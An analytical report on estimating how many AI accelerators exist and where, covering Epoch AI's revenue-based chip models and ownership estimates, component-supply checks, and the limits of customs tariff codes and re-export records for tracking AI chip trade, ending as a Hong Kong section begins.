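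Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates chip numbers from the dollar figures, and its Nvidia model is the most detailed. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025, and keeps the $102.3 billion that Nvidia classed as compute. The rest is networking, which covers the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips. Compute includes some software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95–99% of it as hardware.

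The next step is to divide this revenue among chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives often mention how a product is selling. They said Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the following quarter. Epoch AI's model assumes no sales of minor products such as the L40, a less powerful data-centre GPU, so it counts their revenue as extra H100 sales.

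Prices are the weakest input, because large buyers negotiate privately. Epoch AI gathers press reports, analysts' estimates and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sets a range for each model:

| GPU | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| A100, 2022–23 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200 in GB200 systems | $33,000–42,000 |
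| B300 in GB300 systems | about $38,000–49,000 |

Some of Nvidia's revenue comes from server parts other than GPUs. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server costs 38% more than its GPUs alone. But most buyers seem to get their servers from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, so only part of this premium goes to Nvidia. Epoch AI accounts for this revenue by widening its price ranges instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

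If all $11 billion of that early Blackwell revenue came from B200s in GB200 systems, at a mid-range price of $37,000 each, it would represent about 297,000 GPUs. The high and low ends of the price range give 262,000 and 333,000. Each GPU in these systems is worth about 2.5 H100e, slightly more than a standalone B200, so the middle estimate is roughly 740,000 H100e.

Epoch AI treats prices and product splits as ranges. It runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and reports the median and the middle 90% of the results. For A100s in the first quarter of 2022, a row of the dataset reproduced in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives 147,645 chips, with a range of 113,423 to 191,482, and a median of 46,554 H100e. Epoch AI often leaves figures unrounded so that they add up more accurately, so the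 final digits are not meaningful by themselves. Most of its ranges span roughly a factor of two. It also spreads Nvidia's fiscal quarters over calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales, which smooths out sudden changes in sales.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives the latest global total, roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips are installed some time after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a figure of more than 15 million when the dataset launched in January 2026. The 20 million figure is now well out of date, because Nvidia's revenue in the two quarters to October 2026 was $212 billion, almost as much as in all of fiscal 2026.

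Huang's statement about sales outside China up to October 2025 provides a partial check on Epoch AI's model. He reported four million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and, after Epoch AI converted dies into GPUs, three million Blackwells. The model's figures are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These agree well for a calculation from revenue and press reports, but the 460,000 Blackwells missing from the model amount to over 1.1 million H100e, and the surplus Hoppers offset only 300,000 of that. The remaining gap is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

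The Hopper comparison is also not fully independent. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that, because of a bug, its estimates had used higher Nvidia prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the H100 and H200 count above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. Adjusting to the best available evidence was sensible, but the close match partly reflects that adjustment.

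### The H20 calculation

The H20 is an easier case because Nvidia designed it for one market. ChinaTalk's count of about 1.5 million chips, at $12,000 each, corresponds to almost $18 billion of sales to China. Other reports support a total of that size. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report of over $12 billion in 2024 and Nvidia's figure of $4.6 billion for the quarter to April 2025. These add up to at least $16.6 billion, excluding January 2025, which falls between the two periods. A month at the 2024 rate would add about $1.1 billion.

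Dividing $17.9 billion by $12,000 gives 1.49 million chips, or about 223,000 H100e at the H20's 0.15 H100e each. Other prices change the answer a good deal:

| Assumed price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.79 million | 268,000 |
| $12,000 | 1.49 million | 223,000 |
| $13,000 | 1.38 million | 206,000 |
| $15,000 | 1.19 million | 179,000 |

The highest estimate is one and a half times the lowest, with the revenue and the chip's rating held fixed. Most reports put the H20's 2024 price between $12,000 and $15,000, so the true count may be somewhat below 1.5 million. Reuters also reported an analysts' estimate that about one million H20s were shipped in 2024, for $12 billion in revenue. That estimate may not be independent evidence of a $12,000 price, because the analysts may have used that price to calculate it.

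According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China in the last quarter of H20 sales. At $12,000 per chip, that is about 42,000 chips, or 6,000 H100e, which is small compared with the uncertainty that comes from the price.

### Who owns the chips

*AI Chip Owners* divides the sales totals among companies. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with the company's statements that its four or five largest end customers provide around half of its data-centre revenue. It then uses estimates by Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia to guide how it splits that half. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

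Epoch AI checked these shares against the companies' capital spending. Keeping Meta's estimated share at its 2024 level of 11% would have implied that Nvidia products made up a falling part of Meta's investment in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, so it raised the share.

A company's share of revenue is slightly smaller than its share of chips, because the biggest buyers get discounts. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, the correction is:

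**chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

If the largest buyers purchase half of all chips at a 10% discount, the average price is 0.95 of the full price and theirs is 0.90. Dividing their spending by the average price would therefore undercount their chips by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. To correct for this, Epoch AI increases the largest buyers' chip counts by 3–6%.

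For CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, Epoch AI instead used power capacity to estimate the chips added in 2025. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, up from 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts a year earlier, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. In 2025 it reported only megawatts, so Epoch AI divided the new capacity by the estimated power needs of newer chips and added an allowance for GPUs awaiting installation. The result was about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.9 billion in rental income, close to CoreWeave's reported $5.1 billion.

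By the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

These shares come from sales, spending and analysts' estimates, few of which show where the chips are. xAI is an exception, since Epoch AI based its estimate of about 550,000 H100e on two data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. For most other owners, an analyst needs a separate list of sites to produce a national figure.

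Ownership can be hard to determine. Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing equipment for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, while OpenAI is to use the chips. Epoch AI says it assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria.

About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not list separately, many of them small cloud companies. Some of this share overlaps with what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects meant to strengthen a country's own AI capacity, which provided 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia says the main customers for these projects are based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. It gives no amounts by country, so an analyst cannot work out national totals from this.

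Dividing the total among owners introduces further errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice because it had not subtracted them from the "Other" category. The mistake added about one million H100 equivalents, or 5% of the world total.

### Chips missing from the sales figures

Google long kept its TPUs and rented out their use, so it had no TPU sales to report. Epoch AI instead uses revenue figures from Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up roughly 65–70% of such revenue. From this, Epoch AI derives $8–8.5 billion in custom accelerator revenue, then estimates how much of that came from Google.

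They have no public price for a TPU, so they estimate its production cost and add Broadcom's profit margin:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

Epoch AI now puts the margin between 50% and 65%, so the price is 2.0 to 2.9 times the cost. The same spending would buy 43% more chips at a 50% margin than at a 65% margin. Estimates also depend on the mix of TPU generations. When Epoch AI revised both the mix and the margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, while its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%.

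TPUs have also become harder to attribute to an owner, because Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of them in late 2025 and early 2026. Once Anthropic takes delivery, Epoch AI can no longer assign every TPU to Google.

You and colleagues originally put the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2–3 million. They had counted about 1.3 million at two large sites used by Anthropic and judged that these were roughly half of the total. In March 2026 Epoch AI switched to volumes disclosed by Amazon and cut the estimate to about 1.4 million, well below the range. At 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100e, this removed about 730,000 H100e. Ranges of this kind cover uncertainty about a model's inputs, but not the possibility that its main assumption is wrong.

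Huawei does not publish its output of Ascend chips, and outside estimates differ widely. For 2025, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips and the investment firm Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. It prefers SemiAnalysis's estimate because the work behind it is more detailed, and arrives at about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100 equivalents. Its 90% range of 450,000–620,000 H100 equivalents therefore excludes the Commerce Department's figure. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made, which may not be true.

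Sales disclosures also miss resales. If a cloud company in Singapore buys 1,000 GPUs and later sells 400 to a firm in another country, Nvidia's accounts do not change. The world total stays correct, but 400 chips are counted in the wrong country. Epoch AI assumes that the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI kept the chips attributed to them, and that smuggled chips came mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies.

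### Checking the count against components

Another way to test a sales estimate is to check whether manufacturers could have made that many chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* does this for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It covers three inputs: wafers from TSMC's most advanced production lines, wafers for CoWoS (TSMC's process for joining processor dies and memory in one package), and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside the processor.

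An estimate of finished chips can be checked against the supply of their parts. Suppose that one CoWoS wafer yields 15 working accelerator packages and that the chip's designer received 100,000 such wafers in a year. The designer could have made at most 1.5 million accelerators, so a revenue-based estimate of 2 million would be too high, perhaps because the assumed price was too low. Because chips take time to finish and deliver, Epoch AI assigns parts to the quarter in which manufacturers used them rather than the quarter in which the chips were sold.

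Nvidia never reported H100 and H200 revenue separately, so Epoch AI combines the two chips in its sales model. Each counts as one H100 equivalent (H100e). Memory can help to tell such models apart. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and an H200 has 141, so a million H200s need 61 million gigabytes more than a million H100s.

A chip count that passes this check by fitting within the available supply could still be too high if factories left capacity unused or used it for other products. Outsiders also have to estimate the supply of packaging and memory, and the share of packages that work. Huawei is not among the four designers, so this check does not reduce the disagreement over Ascend output. Nearly all the wafers come from Taiwan wherever the finished chips go, so component data cannot show which countries received the chips.

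For Trainium2, though, the estimate based on components was better than the one based on data centres. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used Amazon's share of CoWoS wafers to predict production of 1.1–1.4 million chips that year. You et al. considered this an underestimate and kept their figure of 2.5 million for the total stock. The later total of about 1.4 million, based on Amazon's disclosures, was much closer to Morgan Stanley's forecast.

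## Customs statistics and tariff codes that do not isolate AI chips

Unlike most chipmakers' accounts, customs records show which border a shipment crossed. But no HS code is specific to AI accelerators, so the published totals also include other computers, parts or chips. An analyst has to estimate the accelerators' share of the reported value before converting that share into a number of chips.

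### How the codes work

In Harmonized System (HS) codes, the first two digits give the chapter, the first four the heading and the first six the subheading. Chapter 84 covers machinery, heading 8471 covers computers and their units, and subheading 8471.50 covers one group of processing units. Customs authorities worldwide use the same six digits and add their own after them. Dell (2019) listed one Inspiron laptop under 8471.30.0100 for the United States and under 8471.30.12, 84713010 and several other codes for other countries. Analysts can therefore compare six-digit totals between countries, but the longer national codes often don't match.

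Accelerators mostly travel under four subheadings:

| Code | Scope | Accelerator goods | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processor and controller chips | Packaged GPUs not yet on a board | Processors for phones, cars and PCs |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers and racks | Ordinary servers, some PC motherboards |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some boards that hold several GPUs | Control and adapter units |
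| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator boards | Gaming cards, memory modules, empty chassis |

Subheading 8542.31 does not isolate AI chips, though it seems the obvious code for them. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses it as a proxy for accelerators and puts world imports at $304 billion in 2023. That is more than two and a half times Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2025, most of which came a year later, in 2024. Most of the $304 billion must have been products other than accelerators, and a chip shipped on its own is counted each time it crosses a border.

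Sources disagree about which tariff codes cover the boards and servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Nvidia classifies its DGX and HGX servers under 8471.50 and its accelerator boards under 8473.30. But *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), puts HGX baseboards, which hold the GPUs and the links between them, under 8471.80. Nvidia's own list, in *Export Regulations*, does not resolve the disagreement because the codes are for information only and come with no warranty that they are right.

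### One GPU under several codes

A packaged GPU that crosses a border by itself counts as a processor under 8542.31. A GPU mounted on a circuit board usually counts as a computer part under 8473.30, and a server containing that board falls under 8471.50. The code depends only on the form in which the product crosses the border, so if a Taiwanese contractor uses a locally packaged GPU and finishes the server before exporting it, neither the GPU nor the board appears separately in the trade data.

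Some GPUs cross two borders under the same tariff code. *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling letter in which U.S. Customs and Border Protection tells an importer how to classify a product, concerns a rack of Nvidia GB300s. Taiwanese compute trays with four GPUs each enter Mexico under 8471.50. Workers there fit 18 trays into a rack with power, cooling and networking equipment, and the rack enters the United States under the same code. If both countries count by the piece, Mexico records 18 units and the United States records one, for the same 72 GPUs. An analyst who assumed eight GPUs per unit would get 144 in Mexico and eight in the United States. Adding the two countries' import values would count the GPUs twice.

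The tariff code for a board can be disputed for years. *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (Wang, 2026), a judgment of the US Court of International Trade, concerned Nvidia boards that a cryptocurrency miner had imported in late 2021, which carried a version of the GA100, the chip used in the A100 accelerator. The importer had declared them as computer parts under 8473.30, and customs had accepted this, but in court the government argued for 8543.90, a residual category for parts of electrical machines. Judge Wang kept them in 8473.30. One reason, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Cryptocurrency Mining Chips Not Excluded from China Tariffs, CIT Rules* (2026), was that the boards do nothing unless connected to a machine with an ordinary processor. If the government had won, importers of similar boards might have declared them outside all four subheadings in the table. The judge also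 had to define "GPU", because both parties had been using the term for both the chip and the whole board.

The parts code can also cover AI equipment without AI chips. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) classified a chassis for SambaNova, an American maker of AI hardware, under 8473.30. The company was importing the chassis without memory or its two AI processors and planned to add them in the United States.

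### Why recorded US chip imports are so small

The disappearance of GPUs into servers is one case of the gap that AEI found in US chip imports. AEI's calculation starts from world chip sales of $627 billion in 2024. It assumes that the United States uses a quarter of the world's chips, in line with its share of world GDP, and makes about a tenth of them. That gives roughly $156 billion of use and, by AEI's figures, $68 billion of production:

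156 − 68 − 40 (recorded imports) = $48 billion

AEI rounds this to $50 billion of net imports that arrive inside other products. The figure depends heavily on the GDP assumption, which nobody has measured directly.

The United States receives only 3% of recorded world chip imports, but the world total counts many chips more than once because they often cross several borders between the wafer and the finished device. AEI's chart of 2023 imports implies a total of about $1.1 trillion, far more than the value of all chips sold the following year. The $40 billion of US chip imports equals about 6% of sales. Much of that $40 billion consists of chips that American factories made, sent abroad for packaging and brought back. Malaysia supplied 24% of US chip imports in 2024 and bought 14% of its own imported chips from the United States.

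The GDP assumption is probably much too low for accelerators, given how much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. An analyst looking for accelerators in US import data should look mainly at computers and computer parts. Taiwan's export figures support this. Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* reports that Taiwan sold the United States $145.8 billion of goods under chapter 84, which includes computers, in 2025, up 127% in a year. Sales under chapter 85, which includes chips, were $28.8 billion, up 21%.

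### The Federal Reserve's three codes

De Soyres and colleagues leave out 8542.31 and add up the other three subheadings. This excludes laptops, which have their own code, and includes GPUs already mounted on boards or installed in servers. World trade in the three subheadings came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. The subheadings' share of all goods trade rose from about 1% in 2018 to about 2% in 2025. The World Trade Organization's definition includes about 100 product lines, among them raw silicon and chipmaking equipment, and covers about 15% of world trade. Reported figures for "AI trade" can therefore differ severalfold because of definitions alone.

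The main advantage of adding the codes is that countries disagree about which one to use. The monthly data behind the note, the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, make it possible to compare American and Taiwanese records of Taiwan's exports to the United States:

| $ billion | 2024, US records | 2024, Taiwanese records | Jan–July 2025, US records | Jan–July 2025, Taiwanese records |
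|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80 | 6.7 | 31.8 | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30 | 25.0 | 6.8 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| Total | 47.6 | 54.5 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

When the codes are added together, the Taiwanese and American totals for 2025 differ by less than 4%, although Taiwan's figure for 8471.80 is almost four times the American one. In 2024 the two countries' figures for 8471.50 agreed, and most of the disagreement seems to have been over goods that Taiwanese exporters declared as computer units and American importers declared as parts. Adding the codes doesn't remove every difference, and the 2024 totals still differ by 15%. But an analyst who used 8471.80 alone could get very different answers depending on which country's records they used.

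Adding the codes together can count the same equipment twice. A board can enter Mexico under 8473.30 and then enter the United States inside a server under 8471.50, and the world total includes both crossings. Mexico imported $17.3 billion under the three codes in the first half of 2025, about 6% of the $272 billion world total, and much of its assembly work is for the American market. Other assembly countries add to the overlap. The world total is a reasonable measure of trade, which is what the Federal Reserve staff wanted, but it would overstate the equipment that reached data centres even if every item were for AI.

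These data also suggest that AEI's $50 billion figure is low. American imports under the three codes were about $128 billion in 2024. If chips made up just 40% of that value, the chips in this equipment would account for the entire $50 billion, before subtracting exports or counting the chips in phones and cars.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

In April 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan had exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March, up 366% from March 2024 and from only $3.4 million in March 2023. The United States was then pressing Malaysia to watch for restricted chips being sent on to China, and the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on May 15, so buyers had a reason to hurry.

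A month later, reports described the goods as GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* put imports at $6.45 billion for January to April, including $2.74 billion in April. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) added that the four-month total already exceeded the $4.88 billion for all of 2024. It also cited a calculation that the February–April imports equalled 13% of Nvidia's expected revenue for the quarter. But Nvidia earns only part of the price of a server, so this does not mean that 13% of its sales went to Malaysia.

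The reports also give different values for March, with $1.87 billion in one, $1.96 billion in another and $2.40 billion in TrendForce's account of the official data. They may have used different codes or later revisions. The figures probably cover 8471.80, the code under which Taiwan records most of the comparable goods it sends to the United States. If so, they include few laptops, though they may include plenty of equipment other than accelerators. Tom's Hardware warns that Taiwan's trade site gives totals only for the whole of heading 8471, which would mix AI servers with cheap laptops. But a social-media post reproduced in the article refers to "HS84718", and the Federal Reserve staff obtained Taiwanese data at six digits. The March 2023 figure of $3.4 million would also be remarkably little for every computer that Taiwan sold to Malaysia that month, when computer parts alone came to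 $27 million.

To turn the $1.87 billion into a number of GPUs, an analyst has to assume an AI share and a price:

**GPUs = value × share spent on AI servers ÷ price per server × GPUs per server**

An eight-GPU server might cost $300,000 with H100s, which is roughly eight GPUs at $27,000 each plus 38% for the rest of the machine. With B200s it might cost $400,000, since Tom's Hardware puts recent accelerators at around $50,000 each. Nobody has published the AI share, so the 40% and 80% below are low and high assumptions.

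| AI share and server price | Servers | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, $300,000 (H100) | 5,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 80%, $400,000 (B200) | 3,750 | 30,000 | 68,000 |
| 40%, $300,000 (H100) | 2,500 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 40%, $400,000 (B200) | 1,870 | 15,000 | 34,000 |

The same month of trade could contain 15,000 GPUs or 40,000. The range is wider in computing power, from 20,000 to 68,000 H100e, and the order of the rows changes because the more expensive servers contain faster chips. For January to April, the first and last rows would give about 138,000 and 52,000 GPUs. Even the highest estimate covers only arrivals from Taiwan, and none of the estimates shows whether the machines stayed in Malaysia.

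### Ways to clean the totals

If customs data include quantities, the average value per unit can help to pin down the AI share. Suppose a country imports 10,000 units worth $1 billion under 8471.50. The average is $100,000, and if AI servers cost $300,000 and everything else $5,000, the AI share of units is:

(100,000 − 5,000) ÷ (300,000 − 5,000) ≈ 32%

That means about 3,220 AI servers, or 25,800 GPUs. Raising the assumed price of the other machines to $20,000 lowers the GPU count only to 22,900. Raising the AI server price to $400,000, with the others back at $5,000, lowers it to 19,200. The method can therefore reduce much of the uncertainty about the unknown share, but it can't remove the uncertainty about prices. It also needs each unit to represent a comparable amount of hardware. The GB300 ruling shows that the same GPUs can arrive as 18 units or as one, and the parts code combines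 memory modules with server chassis.

Value per kilogram avoids part of this problem because putting trays in a rack changes the total weight much less than it changes the unit count. An eight-GPU server that weighs 130 kilograms and costs $300,000 is worth about $2,300 per kilogram, while a 30-kilogram ordinary server that costs $10,000 is worth about $330. But within subheading 8473.30, a 50-gram memory module that costs $300 is worth $6,000 per kilogram. An analyst who kept only the goods with the highest value per kilogram could count memory as AI hardware, and a jump in memory prices would look like a jump in AI hardware shipments.

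Another approach is to subtract what a country imported before the AI boom and treat the rest as AI equipment. In the Federal Reserve data, the choice of base year matters a good deal:

| First half of 2025, $ billion | Total under the three codes | Increase over first half of 2022 | Increase over first half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 272 | 133 | 158 |
| United States | 106 | 66 | 73 |
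| China and Hong Kong | 71 | 36 | 46 |

Moving the base by one year adds $25 billion to the global figure, enough to buy about half a million GPUs at $50,000 each. It changes the American figures by about a tenth and the Chinese figures by more than a quarter. Using a baseline also assumes that purchases of ordinary computers would have stayed flat, which they probably didn't in early 2025, when importers were placing orders early to avoid tariffs and other restrictions.

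China is a test case for the method because Nvidia disclosed its H20 sales. From February to April 2025, imports to China and Hong Kong under the three codes were $24–27 billion higher than in the same months of 2022 or 2023. H20 sales in roughly the same quarter were $4.6 billion. Even if the finished servers cost twice as much as their GPUs, H20s would explain less than $10 billion of the increase. Smuggled accelerators may account for some of the rest, but so could ordinary servers, parts for Chinese computer factories, and goods counted once on entering Hong Kong and again on entering the mainland. Dividing the whole increase by the price of a GPU would therefore greatly overstate legal accelerator imports and would be poor evidence of smuggling.

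A baseline for the Malaysian trade is also hard to choose. Subtracting the March 2023 figure leaves nearly 100% of the March 2025 total as AI equipment, while subtracting the March 2024 figure leaves 79%. The 79% estimate is surely too low in one respect, since the AI boom was well under way by March 2024. But new data centres also need storage and ordinary servers, and either method would count growth in those imports as AI equipment.

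Analysts can filter the data further by trading partner and date. Taiwanese contractors build most AI servers, so a sudden rise in imports from Taiwan is better evidence of AI server imports than a rise in total imports. Tom's Hardware found that Taiwan's exports to Malaysia began to climb in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls on sales to China. The timing is consistent with a shift of AI equipment towards Malaysia, but doesn't show whether the equipment was for Chinese customers to use there or for shipment onwards. Filtering by partner also misses machines that pass through other assembly countries. An American total limited to imports from Taiwan could miss the GB300 racks from Mexico, depending on whether the data record country of origin or country of shipment.

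### Finer national codes

The United States has a ten-digit line for graphics processors, 8542.31.0040. According to Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40 Graphic Processing Units (GPUs)*, a guide to US export codes, exporters report quantities under it by number, which is what an analyst would want. But de Soyres and colleagues found that American imports under the line are far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. They suggest that GPUs have usually been installed in cards or servers before they reach the border.

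Even ten-digit tariff codes do not separate AI cards and servers from other goods. The GB300 rack, whose GPUs alone would cost about $3 million at Epoch AI's assumed prices, belongs in 8471.50.0150. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) put a small PC motherboard with an AMD processor under the same code. The parts code, 8473.30.5100, also covers a mix of products. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) assigned that device to the same code as SambaNova's chassis without processors.

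Including more tariff codes doesn't necessarily make a chip count more accurate. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort US ten-digit codes by their relevance to AI infrastructure. According to Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, the model classified 645 of 18,364 codes as highly relevant, including one for refined copper. This broad selection suits Waugh's purpose of measuring how data-centre building affects trade, but copper and cooling equipment only add noise to a count of accelerators. Horwich puts AI-relevant imports at $379 billion in 2025, while Waugh's abstract puts them at 23% of US imports. Total goods imports are above $3 trillion, so 23% would be nearly twice Horwich's figure, and the two estimates presumably cover different sets of goods.

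Descriptions of individual shipments can identify an accelerator by its model name. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of Taiwan's recorded computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025. Such records give much firmer evidence about particular goods than the total for a tariff code, but nobody knows what fraction of the trade they cover, and they are unreliable when the cargo is falsely described. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026, uses customs records more broadly to estimate national shares.

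### A tariff line based on performance

The US semiconductor tariff of January 2026 shows that a customs code can single out particular AI chips. The proclamation, printed in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), created heading 9903.79.01 with a 25% duty. Importers declare this heading in addition to the normal code. It applies to goods in 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 that are, or contain, a logic chip meeting one of these tests:

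- total processing performance (TPP) above 14,000 and below 17,500, with memory bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second;
- TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with memory bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 gigabytes per second.

Importers calculate TPP from the manufacturer's published ratings, using the method in the BIS export controls. The words "or contain" address the problem of GPUs hidden in servers by extending the definition to any server with a qualifying chip. However, the definition does not cover bare chips classified under 8542.31.

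Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as covered, and the two windows fit these products. An H100 has the right TPP for the first window but its memory is too slow, and a B200 is too fast for either. As issued, the tariff therefore does not separate most of the accelerators entering the United States from gaming cards and ordinary servers. They all go under heading 9903.79.02, which covers goods that are in the three subheadings but fail the tests.

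The headings could yield unusually good data on the H200. Imports for most American uses are exempt from the duty but still have separate headings. Heading 9903.79.03 covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, and others cover repairs, research, startups, consumer products, industry and the public sector. H200s on their way to China through an American testing laboratory fit none of these descriptions, so they should be subject to the duty under 9903.79.01. If the government published values for that heading, outsiders could check the China trade without relying on Nvidia's accounts. The check would be imperfect, since the heading might also include imports for smaller American data centres.

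A tariff line meant for statistics would need a minimum rather than narrow ranges. A total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, the simplest threshold in the export controls, would cover the A100, H100, H200 and B200, but also Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. Adding a minimum memory bandwidth of 1,500 gigabytes per second would exclude the RTX 4090, which has about 1,000, but not its successor, the RTX 5090, which has about 1,800. Whoever maintained the line would have to revise it as gaming cards improved.

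The unit of quantity matters as much as the threshold. If customs counted articles, a 72-GPU rack would still count the same as a single board. If importers instead declared the total TPP of the qualifying chips in a shipment, analysts could divide that total by 15,832 to get H100e without guessing a price, a share or a server size. Customs officers can't tell a machine's TPP by looking at it, so they would have to check the declared model against a datasheet.

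Any country could add its own tariff line for AI chips after the shared six digits, but totals would be comparable only if its trading partners adopted the same definition. A common six-digit code would take much longer. The next edition of the Harmonized System takes effect in January 2028, and the committee that drafts it finished the main work in 2025, so a new proposal for AI chips would probably have to wait for the following edition, in the early 2030s.

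## Re-exports and trade records that do not match

A server can cross several borders on its way to a data centre, and customs officials at each one have to record a partner country. Importing and exporting countries follow different rules for choosing that country, so their records of the same shipment can differ even when both are filed honestly. This makes it harder to use mismatched records as evidence that restricted chips reached China through Malaysia.

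### Which country customs names

Under the UN's 2010 rules for trade statistics, importing countries should record where goods originated, and exporting countries should record the last destination they know of. The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019), a guide to reconciling such records, gives the example of a tractor made in country A. A wholesaler in country B buys it and later sells it to a customer in country C. Country A records an export to B, and B records an export to C. But C records an import from A, which has no matching entry in A's export statistics.

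The UN also recommends that importers record the country of consignment, which is roughly the country that sent the goods (B in the tractor example). China collects both origin and consignment, so its statisticians can tell a server made in Malaysia from one that was only sent from there. Outsiders need to know whether a published figure is by origin or by consignment. If a distributor in Malaysia sells a Taiwanese-built server to a Chinese company, China's imports by origin should show it under Taiwan.

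A server's country of origin can be unclear. If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server using GPU boards from Taiwan, the server counts as Malaysian only if customs considers the assembly a substantial change. Two countries may decide this differently for the same server.

### Re-exports, transit and free zones

Foreign goods can leave a country in several ways, and the statistics include only some of them:

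- **Re-exports** count in both a country's imports and its exports.
- **Goods in transit** pass through on the way to somewhere else. They never enter the customs territory, or enter it only temporarily, so trade statistics leave them out.
- **Goods in free zones and bonded warehouses** are in places where owners can hold foreign goods without paying import duty. The UN recommends counting these goods when they arrive from abroad. Some countries count them only when the owner releases them for domestic use, which may be months later.

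A declared re-export does not distort an estimate of a national stock, because the import adds the chip and the export removes it. But most countries don't separate re-exports from their other exports. According to the OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026), only about 30% report the value and destination of their re-exports, and around 20% also report where the goods came from. For a country like Malaysia, which both imports and makes servers, total server exports do not show how many of the machines had earlier been imported.

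The OECD identified about $905 billion of re-exports in 2024, or 4% of world goods exports. Re-exports can cause large mismatches in chip trade records. American and Mexican figures for US semiconductor exports to Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion that year. The United States counts Asian chips that it sends on to Mexico as exports to Mexico, while Mexico counts them as imports from Asia.

### Hong Kong

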